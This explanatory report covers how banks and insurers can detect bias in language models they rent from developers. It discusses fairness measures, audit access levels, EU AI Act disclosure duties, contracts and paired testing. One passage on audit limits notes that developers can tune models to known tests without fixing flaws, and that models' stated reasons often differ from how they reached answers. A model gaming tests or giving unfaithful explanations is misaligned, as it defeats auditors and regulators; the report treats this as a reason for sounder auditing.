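# Detecting and reducing bias in third-party generative AI when the training data cannot be inspected

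## Developers, deployers and the measures of unfair treatment

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or other content after training on very large collections of existing material. The most important ones for lending and insurance are language models, which take in text (an instruction, a loan application, a doctor's report) and return text. Banks and insurers seldom train these models themselves. They rent or download one that another company has built, so they also get any bias the model learned in training.

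The company that trains a model and offers it to others is the developer. The lender or insurer that uses the model in its own decisions is the deployer. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line between "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems, and as Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, point out, most of its requirements fall on providers. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system around somebody else's model can end up as a provider too. (Their work is a staff discussion paper from the ACPR, France's supervisor of banks and insurers, and does not express the ACPR's official position.)

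A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs on the developer's computers. The deployer sends text and gets text back, but cannot see the processing in between. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and examine them to study what the model learned. Developers usually don't release the training data for either kind of model, so even a deployer with the weights can seldom inspect that data.

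### How a language model enters a decision

When a baker applies for a business loan with a covering letter, two years of bank statements and a tax return, a language model can affect the application in four ways.

The bank can give the model the whole file and have it recommend approval or refusal. This use is the easiest to check, because the output is close to a decision and anyone can count how often the model recommends approval for each group.

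The bank can instead have the generative model turn the letter into a variable, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how stable the business seems, and feed that score into the statistical model that makes the lending decision. An insurer can do the same with a claims handler's notes. Nobody reads the letter again after that, and the score doesn't show whether the generative model took off a point for clumsy English.

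In the third use, the model summarises the file and a person decides. The problem here is what the summaries include or omit. If one summary mentions an old overdraft and the summary of a similar file leaves it out, the underwriter unknowingly works from unequal evidence.

Finally, the model can draft the reasons that the bank gives the baker for a refusal. The bank has already made its decision by then, so comparing approval rates cannot detect unfair treatment here. The quality of the reasons may still differ between groups, and an applicant who receives a vague or wrong reason cannot correct a mistake or prepare a better application.

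As of July 2026, Chhun and colleagues describe generative AI in finance as growing quickly but not yet deployed on a large scale for uses likely to raise serious fairness problems. They worry about generated text feeding into decisions on credit applications. The harm would be a familiar one, a refused loan, but the opaque system involved would make it harder to find. They propose applying the standard fairness measures to the whole process, from application to final decision, with the language model treated as one step. That makes sense because the standard measures need decisions to count and usually outcomes to check them against, and generated text alone provides neither.

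### Disparity, bias and discrimination

Chhun and colleagues distinguish between disparity, bias and discrimination, words that people use interchangeably. A disparity is a systematic statistical difference between groups in a model's outputs or performance. It may have a good explanation. For example, a lending model that uses income will score groups with different incomes differently. A bias is a disparity that departs from some stated standard, such as equal accuracy, so anyone who alleges bias has to name the standard. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm and the law, so identifying it takes judgement as well as measurement.

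In American mortgage lending, the overall gap in denial rates is much larger than the gap between similar applicants. In 2018 and 2019 lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, used confidential supervisory data to compare applicants with similar credit scores, debts, loan sizes and other risk factors, and found a gap of 2 percentage points. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found about 8. Even the 2 points probably overstate unequal treatment by lenders, because the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders, which suggests that risk factors missing from the data explain part of it. The original disparity still matters, because the differences in credit scores and debt partly result from discrimination elsewhere, for instance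 in the labour market, which the study deliberately left aside.

US law has two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Two federal financial regulators dropped disparate impact from their supervision of lenders after a 2025 executive order. European law makes a roughly parallel distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The law firm Ogletree warns that adverse-impact analysis in employment cases is a statistical method for comparing outcomes across groups, not a third theory of discrimination.

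A gap in outcomes between groups is only the first step in a disparate impact case. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), whoever brings the case must choose the right population for comparison, show that the gap is statistically significant and link it to a particular practice. The firm can then defend the practice as a business necessity. In lending, regulators may ask for evidence that a less discriminatory model would not have served the business well enough.

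Language models don't fit this scheme neatly. Suppose a bank's model recommends approving one applicant and refusing another whose file is identical except for a first name common among Black Americans. The bank has treated two people differently because of a clue to race, which looks like disparate treatment, but nobody at the bank intended it or knew about it.

### Why deleting race or sex does not remove it

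The first name in that example is a proxy, a seemingly neutral piece of information that partly reveals a protected characteristic. Postcode, type of telephone and spending habits can also be proxies. For a long time, the usual precaution in finance was to delete the protected characteristic and let the model use the rest, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Chhun and colleagues call it obsolete because models with many variables can reconstruct the deleted characteristic.

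The arithmetic is worth seeing. Suppose a variable follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Guessing a person's group from that one variable succeeds about 54 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If there are $n$ such variables, independent of one another, the success rate of the best guess is

$$\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n}),$$

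where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 variables that gives 84 percent, and with 400 it gives almost 98 percent. Real variables overlap, so the climb is slower in practice, but no single variable has to look suspicious for the collection to give the group away.

Deleting information about protected characteristics is even harder with language models. A bank can at least remove a column from a spreadsheet, but a letter can reveal the same information through names, schools, a street address, word choice and grammar, and removing all of these would leave little of the text.

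Blindness to race also does not equalise results, even when it works as intended. The automated underwriting systems of US government mortgage programmes are not allowed to use race or proxies such as neighbourhood. Bhutta and colleagues found that the systems still recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants, whose measured credit risk was higher on average. Some measures of fairness would count this gap as unfair and others would not.

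### Three families of group measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compare how a model treats different groups, and nearly all belong to one of three families. For a loan decision, $G$ is the applicant's group, $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay the loan, and $\hat{Y}=1$ if the lender approves it.

Independence holds when the approval rate is the same in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

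This family of measures is the simplest because it requires only the decisions. It does not account for whether applicants can repay, so a bank that approved half of each group by lottery would satisfy it.

Separation holds when people who would behave the same way have the same chance of approval, whatever their group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0,1.$$

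Put less formally, good borrowers in both groups get loans equally often, and so do bad ones. The two groups have equal error rates.

Sufficiency turns the condition round. It holds when a decision means the same thing in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=d, G=a)=P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=d, G=b) \quad \text{for } d=0,1.$$

Among approved applicants the same share repays in each group, and among refused applicants the same share would have repaid.

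A lender has to estimate part of both separation and sufficiency, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of Black defendants high risk, against 23 percent of White defendants. Defenders of the program replied that among defendants labelled high risk, similar shares of both groups went on to reoffend. Both sides could be right about the numbers because, as Chhun and colleagues explain, ProPublica was measuring separation and the defenders were measuring sufficiency.

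### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The measure that compliance departments know best belongs to the independence family. The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the comparison group:

$$\text{AIR}=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which federal agencies generally regard such a ratio in hiring or promotion as evidence of adverse impact.

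The four-fifths rule is now used much more broadly than it was at first. Watkins and colleagues show that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Fairness software has nonetheless applied the threshold well beyond employment, including in products for mortgage lenders. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still presents the rule as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States.

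The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

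The scientific case for 0.80 was always weak. Chhun and colleagues find no basis for treating a 20 percent difference as the general border between fair and unfair, and they note that the rule works badly where approval rates are very high or very low. In the mortgage figures above, if every application that lenders did not deny counts as a favourable decision, the rate for Black applicants is 82 percent. Even if lenders had denied no White applicants, the ratio would have been 0.82, which passes. A denial rate more than twice as high therefore passes too, because the ratio compares approval rates and most applicants are approved.

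With small samples, the rule can also flag differences that are due to chance. If a lender approves 8 of 10 applicants from one group and 6 of 10 from another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which is low enough to be flagged, though chance alone could easily produce that gap.

### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay it. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those people. The adverse impact ratio is 600/800, or 0.75, so the model fails the four-fifths rule even though all its predictions are correct.

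To reach a ratio of 0.80, the lender would have to approve 40 people in group B who will default, refuse 50 in group A who would repay, or do some of each. Someone might defend this, for example on the ground that past discrimination explains why fewer people in group B can repay. But they would be defending a change to correct predictions, and the ratio alone isn't enough to judge whether they are right.

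Real models make mistakes, which worsens the conflict between the measures. The table compares the perfect model with three imperfect ones on the same 2,000 applicants. Each imperfect model satisfies one family of measures.

| Model | Approved, A / B | Adverse impact ratio | Repayers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B | Approved who repay, A / B | Refused who would have repaid, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
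| Perfect prediction | 800 / 600 | 0.75 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Independence | 700 / 700 | 1.00 | 87.5% / 100% | 0% / 25% | 100% / 86% | 33% / 0% |
| Separation | 740 / 580 | 0.78 | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 97% / 93% | 31% / 14% |
| Sufficiency | 800 / 400 | 0.50 | 90% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 40% / 40% |

In the sufficiency row, a good borrower has a 90 percent chance of getting a loan in group A but a 60 percent chance in group B, even though every decision is equally reliable in both groups.

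A little algebra shows that these conflicts are not an accident of the numbers chosen. Let $p$ be a group's repayment rate, $t$ the share of its repayers whom the model approves, and $f$ the share of its defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is

$$tp+f(1-p)=f+(t-f)p.$$

Under separation, both groups have the same $t$ and $f$, so their approval rates differ by $(t-f)(p_A-p_B)$. When $p_A \neq p_B$, this difference is zero only if $t=f$, and a model with $t=f$ is useless because it approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. A useful model therefore cannot satisfy both separation and independence when $p_A \neq p_B$.

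The share of approved applicants who repay is

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

With the same $t$ and $f$ in both groups, this share is higher where $p$ is higher, unless $f=0$. If $f=0$ but the model still refuses some repayers, the groups differ in the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Separation and sufficiency can therefore both hold only when the model makes no errors (or in degenerate cases, such as a model that gets every case wrong). Chhun and colleagues state the impossibility without this exception, but the first row of the table is an example of it.

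Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold here, because the two groups repay at different rates, 80 and 60 percent. A group's overall repayment rate is the average of the rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by the number in each. If both groups had the same approval rate, as independence requires, and the same repayment rate after each decision, as sufficiency requires, their overall repayment rates would be equal.

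A deployer therefore has to choose a measure, based partly on why it thinks the repayment rates differ. Chhun and colleagues associate independence with the view that the gap is a product of history that lenders should not carry forward, and sufficiency with the view that it reflects real differences in risk. Separation falls somewhere between the two. The choice also depends on which mistake does more damage. Sufficiency suits a lender worried about loans that borrowers cannot repay, while separation suits one worried about turning away people who would have repaid.

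## Why bias is harder to find without the training data, and what developers disclose

### How a lender audits a scorecard it trained itself

The choice of a fairness measure depends partly on why groups differ. A lender that trained a conventional scorecard can investigate this because it has the data and can run the training again. A scorecard is a formula that gives points for things like income and missed payments and converts the total into an estimate of the chance of repayment. For example, a bank might have fitted its scorecard to 50,000 past loans, each described by 20 variables.

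The auditor first counts how many borrowers from each group are in the data. If 1,500 of the loans went to one minority group and 60 of those borrowers defaulted, the bank has only three defaults per variable from which to learn what predicts default in that group. Training will not compensate for this because, as Chhun and colleagues point out, minimising the average error favours the majority. The minority group makes up 3 percent of the data, so if the scorecard's error rate for it doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the overall error rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

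The auditor then checks the labels, which are the outcomes the scorecard learned to predict. If the label is "an underwriter approved this loan", the scorecard has learned to copy the underwriters, including any prejudice they had. A label such as "the borrower missed three payments" is better but can still mislead, for example if branch staff let customers they knew postpone a payment but recorded everyone else's as missed. The auditor can check a sample of old files for this and correct the labels.

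The auditor looks for proxies by measuring how well each variable, alone and in combination with others, predicts a borrower's group, and how much it improves the prediction of default. A postcode that predicts ethnicity but barely improves the prediction of default may be a proxy.

Finally, the bank retrains the scorecard without the postcode and compares the two versions on the same applicants. Nothing else has changed, so if the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.86 and the predictions stay about as accurate, the bank has found both a cause and a remedy. The test can miss a cause if the remaining variables carry the same information as the postcode, but retraining takes minutes, so the bank can try again with several variables left out.

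### Where the same audit fails for a language model

A bank that uses another company's language model cannot count how many people from each demographic group appear in the training data, because it doesn't have the data. The developer might not be able to count them either, because web pages rarely state the race of the person who wrote them or of the people they describe. Loan records, by contrast, can include the borrower's age or sex.

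Checking the labels fails for a different reason. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word of existing text, and the right answer is whatever somebody wrote. If landlords on a forum complain about tenants with foreign names, a model that predicts those complaints well is doing its task correctly, so an auditor has no faulty label to fix.

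The bank can still do part of the search for proxies. It can test how well a simple statistical model predicts an applicant's group from the letters it has received from applicants. This shows which clues are available to the language model, but not which of them affect its answers.

The bank cannot retrain the model without a suspect document, so it loses the one step that isolated a cause. The user of a closed model cannot retrain it at all. With an open-weight model, the bank can train further on its own examples, but it cannot remove a document the model has already learned from. Even the developer could hardly afford a full training run for every suspicion.

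### Difficulties that the data would not cure

Even if a developer handed over the training data, no one could read all of it. The *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, gives 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as an example of a training set's size. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take one person about 170,000 years.

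Programs can search datasets that are too large for people to read, and they sometimes find harmful material. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites searches of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Such content is objectionable wherever it appears, but a tendency to connect certain surnames with unreliability could be spread over millions of passages, none of which would look wrong by itself.

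Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that the same training data can produce many models, which can differ in fairness as well as accuracy, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and other settings. They conclude that an auditor often cannot establish how a system behaves from its training data alone. The scorecard audit avoided this problem only because the bank could also rerun the training. Without that ability, the data is much less useful to an auditor than experience with scorecards would suggest.

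After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. The model can pick up the raters' biases this way, so Casper and colleagues would want to know whether the raters were a representative group. This later training can also hide a bias left over from pretraining. Chhun and colleagues think it mainly changes the model's surface behaviour, so a model may answer simple questions impeccably but still show the bias when questions are long, indirect, multilingual or oddly phrased. They cite only one paper for the claim about surface behaviour, which is thin support for a statement about models in general, but the possibility is still a good reason to test with realistic letters as well as short questions.

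Some bias comes from the deployer. If the bank instructs the model, in the prompt it sends with every file, to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign, the model may mark down women who took time off to raise children. The developer's data would not reveal this, but the bank can read and change its own prompt.

Errors are also harder to define for a generative system. A scorecard's prediction turns out right or wrong, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers. One summary of a baker's file might open with eleven years of steady trading and another with a weak March, and both could be accurate. The bank has to decide what counts as an error before it can compare error rates between groups. It also has to work out who belongs to which group, since, as Chhun and colleagues note, people don't usually tell a generative system which group they belong to.

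Developers also update their models. An audit of the data behind one version does not cover the next, and the developer may change the later stages of training without changing the original text collection.

### Whether testing behaviour is enough

These problems support the view that auditors should ignore the training data and test what the model does. Cen and Alur, who come close to this view, compare four things an auditor might ask for: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model, and the trained model itself. Because only the trained model shows how the actual system behaves, they treat black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and observe outputs, as the minimum for any audit. They liken it to crash-testing a car without being able to take it apart.

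Black-box testing also has practical advantages. It exposes no trade secrets, works before the bank has processed any real applications, and can be repeated on several developers' models. According to Cen and Alur, it is harder to fool than a test of people, because a hiring manager who knows about an audit can pretend to have different preferences. New York City's law on automated hiring tools already requires a bias audit that can be done without the training data. The audit compares selection rates between groups, using records of past use or, where there are too few, test data.

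Casper and colleagues argue that testing outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A loan file with just ten features that can each take five values has nearly ten million versions, even if the wording stays the same. Output tests can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that the model has none. The results also depend on who designed the questions. A developer that knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because its stated reasons often don't match how it reached that answer.

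Those last objections weaken Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the bank tests the version it uses, with the same prompt and filters, on the sort of files it receives. Developers also have a commercial interest in whether black-box testing is considered enough. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs, and they call the claim unsubstantiated.

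A lender can find bias in a model without seeing its training data. If the model recommends approval less often for one group across 2,000 pairs of otherwise identical files, the bank has found a disparity, and nothing in the training data could change that result. If the pairs show no difference, the bank has learned about files like those but little about others. Training data alone would not be enough to find bias either.

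Information about the training data would still help the bank decide where to aim its tests, for example at letters in a language that the data barely covers. It could also show whether published test questions were in the training set, in which case a good score may only show that the model was trained on the answers. The bank also can't determine the developer's intentions from the model's behaviour, and intentions matter in much of American law. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" in ranking posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An early review of the training procedure could have made the company justify that weighting.

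### Levels of access and the three layers of assessment

Most writing on the subject uses Casper and colleagues' four levels of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box". Chhun and colleagues divide the assessment of a generative system into a representational layer (associations inside the model), a behavioural layer (the model's outputs) and an allocative layer (the decisions that use those outputs). The table combines the two schemes and adds the records that a deployer already has.

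| Access | What the tester has | What this allows | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Queries and answers | Paired tests, standard test sets, attempts to provoke bias | Behavioural |
| Output probabilities (one kind of grey-box) | The probability of each possible next word | Finding differences too small to change the answer | Behavioural |
| Internals (white-box) | The weights and the model's intermediate calculations | Looking for group information inside the model, training it further | Representational |
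| Documents and data (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, methods, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to its source, aiming tests better | None directly |
| The deployer's own records | Prompts, logs, final decisions | Comparing decisions between groups | Allocative |

Access to output probabilities is a small addition that can save a lot of work. Suppose the model gives the word "approve" a probability of 0.81 for one applicant name and 0.74 for another. If the bank's settings always select the most likely word, the model outputs "approve" for both names and the difference is hidden. If the settings select words at random according to their probabilities, the bank would need hundreds of runs per name to find the gap reliably, but it could see the gap immediately from the probabilities. The probabilities are less useful when a model writes out its reasoning at length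 first, because that reasoning largely determines the verdict.

Access to a model's internals could provide evidence that it lacks a particular bias. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. If no statistical test can recover the user's politics from the model's internal calculations, that is better evidence against the problem than any number of innocuous answers. In principle the same reasoning applies to an applicant's ethnicity, although the auditor may simply have missed the information.

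Chhun and colleagues want the three layers used together, with more detail where the risk is higher. Assessing behaviour alone can miss associations that the chosen prompts didn't trigger, and assessing the internals alone doesn't show whether the associations it finds harm anyone. But most banks can't assess the representational layer unless the model is open-weight or their own. Assessing the allocative layer, which is closest to what discrimination law covers, requires almost nothing from the developer, since the bank makes the decisions and keeps the records.

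Later papers use the same terms but change some of their meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) follows Casper and colleagues closely, with grey-box access including black-box, white-box including both, and outside-the-box remaining separate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts some further training of the model as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues reserved it for white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box describes a company that deploys somebody else's model and has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the system looks up, but neither the weights nor the training data. Nearly every bank with a rented model has grey-box access by that definition, though many have only black-box access to the model itself as Casper and colleagues define it. A bank that reports a "grey-box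 audit" should therefore list what its testers could see.

Deeper access is still uncommon. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access to the most advanced models is often limited to queries and left to the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that methods that need only outputs become more attractive as competition makes companies more secretive about their data and designs.

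### What the AI Act requires developers to disclose, and to whom

European law obliges developers to document their training data, but most of what they write about bias goes to the authorities. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. They must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give a shorter set of information to firms that build the model into their own systems, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

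Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the information a developer must prepare and give on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, and to national authorities. This includes how the developer obtained and selected the data, the data's scope and main characteristics, and methods for detecting identifiable biases. Annex XII lists what firms building on the model receive. The only data details it requires are the type, the provenance and the "curation methodologies", such as cleaning and filtering, and it does not mention bias.

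Chhun and colleagues tell firms without access to a model's internals that they can rely on the developer's technical documentation, including its methods for detecting and mitigating bias, and they refer to Annex XI. That is the wrong annex for a bank. The *Model Documentation Form* makes the division plain, row by row:

| Item on the form | AI Office and national authorities | Firms that build on the model |
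|---|---|---|
| Type of data and broad provenance (web crawling, user data and so on) | On request | Yes |
| Cleaning and other processing | On request | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | On request | Not routinely |
| Subject areas, regions and languages covered | On request | Not routinely |
| Methods for addressing identifiable biases | On request | Not routinely |

Even the authorities may learn little from the entry on bias. Developers are asked to describe the methods they used, "if any", in a recommended 200 words, but not to say whether the methods worked.

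Some banks will not receive the Annex XII information either, because the Act guarantees it only to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model. A bank that builds its own credit tool around a language model can qualify as such a provider, but one that buys a finished tool from a software company generally doesn't. In that case the software company receives the information, and the bank gets it only if their contract requires the company to pass it on.

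Open-weight models can come with even less documentation. Article 53 exempts developers from both sets of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, as it does the most powerful models. Developers must still publish the public summary, which is somewhat useful because it describes where the text came from, but readers can't tell from a list of sources how those sources portray different groups of people.

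The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits developers who sign it to give firms building on their models additional information if the firms need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Developers must answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. A bank could plausibly use this commitment to request the 200 words on bias, but the code is voluntary and the commitment is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

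The bank's argument that it needs the information to comply with the Act will also become stronger once the duties for high-risk systems apply. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The law firm Orrick reports in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Until the duties apply, a developer can reply that the bank does not yet need the information to meet them.

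Under the same code, a national authority assessing a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to obtain the model's documentation from the developer, limited to what is strictly necessary. The recipients must keep it confidential. A supervisor could therefore know more about the bank's model than the bank does, but not be free to share that information.

### System cards and the transparency index

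Many developers voluntarily publish a system card with each new model, reporting the tests they ran on it before release. These cards cover bias only briefly. In one from early 2026, Anthropic gives about three of its many pages to bias evaluations, which cover political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says results on bias and related topics were generally as good as or better than those of Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 5, it reports that performance was similar to that of earlier models.

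A lender might be tempted to file such a result as evidence of fairness, so it is worth knowing how a BBQ score works. A typical question describes an older and a younger person and asks which of them is forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that the text does not say. Let $a$ be the share of such questions that the model answers correctly, $m$ the number in which it picks one of the people instead, and $b$ the number of those picks that match the stereotype. The bias score is

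$$(1-a)\left(\frac{2b}{m}-1\right).$$

A model might correctly decline to guess on 990 questions out of 1,000 and pick the stereotyped person in the other ten. Its bias score would be $0.01 \times 1$, or 1 percent, which looks excellent. The score is low because the model rarely guesses, even though every guess it makes is stereotyped.

A model that scores loan applications has to give an answer for each file, so a tendency to decline to guess doesn't protect anyone. The benchmark's other questions supply the missing information and test whether the model uses it when it contradicts the stereotype. That is closer to reading a loan file, but these are still short questions about people in everyday situations, without bank statements, the bank's own prompt or a decision to lend. A sudden rise in the bias score between versions would be a good reason to investigate, but a lender can learn very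 little from a low score about who will get a loan.

Comparing developers on these results is difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition of a yearly index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of 2023. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so it remains unclear whether any model in the index had seen the test questions during training.

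The 18-point fall somewhat overstates the decline, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies. But most companies that were scored in both years also lost points, including Amazon (2), OpenAI (14) and Meta (29), and some withdrew information they had published earlier.

For a bank choosing a supplier, the differences between companies are more useful than the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers. Open weights were a poor guide to transparency. Among companies that release them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. The scores measure only disclosure, so a company could score well by fully documenting a badly biased model. They also cover models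 such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### What a contract can secure

A bank has the most influence over a developer before signing a contract. Developers will rarely share their training data, for the secrecy reasons already described, but several commitments that are easier for them to make would help the bank more.

Notice of changes is probably the most valuable. Test results apply to a particular version of the model, so if the developer replaces that version without notice, the bank's evidence describes a system it no longer uses. The contract can let the bank stay on a named version until a set date and require a period when both the old and new versions are available, so that the bank can run the same files through each and compare the results. The clause should cover filters and hidden instructions as well as the model's weights,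 since changing any of them can change the answers. The transparency index records whether developers disclose a versioning protocol and a change log, so a buyer can check their normal practice in advance.

The contract should spell out the bank's testing rights because a fairness test can look like misuse. The bank may send thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, which could hit a usage limit or violate the developer's acceptable-use rules. The contract can allow such tests, provide enough capacity for them, and let the bank keep the results and show them to a supervisor or an outside auditor. If the developer can supply output probabilities, the bank should ask for them too.

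Developers can give auditors access to internals or data without handing over copies. Casper and colleagues describe auditors developing their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submitting them to run on the real ones. They also suggest letting auditors work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. A large bank, or several small ones sharing an auditor, could ask for either. A bank could more simply ask the developer to answer written questions within a fixed time. The 14 days in the European code are a reasonable model, even for an American bank to which the code doesn't apply.

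The contract should also oblige the developer to cooperate with examiners. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of someone who can see only inputs and outputs and needs the model holder's cooperation to learn more. The bank cannot give a supervisor information it does not have, but it can have the developer agree to answer the supervisor's questions directly and in confidence, and to keep the tested version and its documentation for as long as someone might challenge decisions made with it. European signatories of the code already keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. That commitment does not cover the model itself, so a bank that may need to rerun a disputed application has to negotiate separately for the model to be kept.

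## Paired tests that change one attribute of an applicant

Once a bank has the right to test a developer's model, it can begin with a paired test. The bank takes a loan application, makes a copy in which only the applicant's name or stated race is different, sends both versions to the model and compares the answers. Income, debts and credit history are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference in the answers. Black-box access is enough for this test, and the bank needs no record of who repaid.

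### From matched résumés to matched loan files

Social scientists developed the method to study employers. In a correspondence experiment, they send out made-up résumés with similar qualifications but names that suggest different races or sexes, and count how many of each get a reply. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* because they found no clear guidance, in regulations or research, on how to audit a model that helps choose staff.

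In one respect, paired tests work better on a model than on a person. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers have to vary other details or send the two versions to different employers, and both add noise. A model carries nothing over from one request to the next unless the deployer supplies the earlier exchange, so a bank can have the same model assess both versions of an application independently. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, point out that neither audits of people nor statistical studies of past loans allow this.

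### How to run the test

The tester starts by choosing applications. Past ones are better than invented ones because their incomes, debts and house prices fit together realistically. The sample should include plenty of borderline applications, since a model may approve a very strong one under any name. But a gap measured on borderline applications will overstate the gap among all customers, so the tester should report the mix of strong, borderline and weak applications with the results.

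The choice of signal is harder, and it affects the result more than one might expect.

Stating the applicant's race outright makes it clear what the model is reacting to, but a bank would rarely include it in a real prompt. A name is more realistic because nearly every letter and bank statement carries one, but people disagree about which race a given name suggests. Bowen and colleagues therefore took names from a published list and kept only those that more than 80 percent of survey respondents had associated with the same race.

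A neighbourhood is also a realistic signal, but a weak one where different groups live side by side. Dialect can be used only when the file contains free text. The tester might rewrite the baker's covering letter in African American English, or with the grammar of someone whose first language is Spanish. This comes closest to how a real letter reveals its author's background. It is also the hardest signal to control, because rewriting a sentence may make it less formal or slightly change its meaning, and the model may be reacting to those changes rather than to the dialect.

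Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, the bank's prompt, the layout of the file and the settings that control randomness. The signal also has to change everywhere it appears. If the baker's name is on the letter, the bank statements and the tax return, and the tester changes only the letter, the application will contain mismatched names, which the model may reasonably treat as a sign of fraud.

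The tester then sends each version in a separate request, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, and compares the results. The comparison depends on how the bank uses the model. For a recommendation to approve or deny, the tester counts the pairs in which the answers differ. For a score, an interest rate or a claim payment, the tester averages the differences within pairs. If the model writes summaries, the tester can list the facts that matter, such as an old overdraft, and count how often the summaries of each version mention them. If it drafts reasons for refusal, the tester can sort them into categories and compare these between versions.

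### McNemar's test

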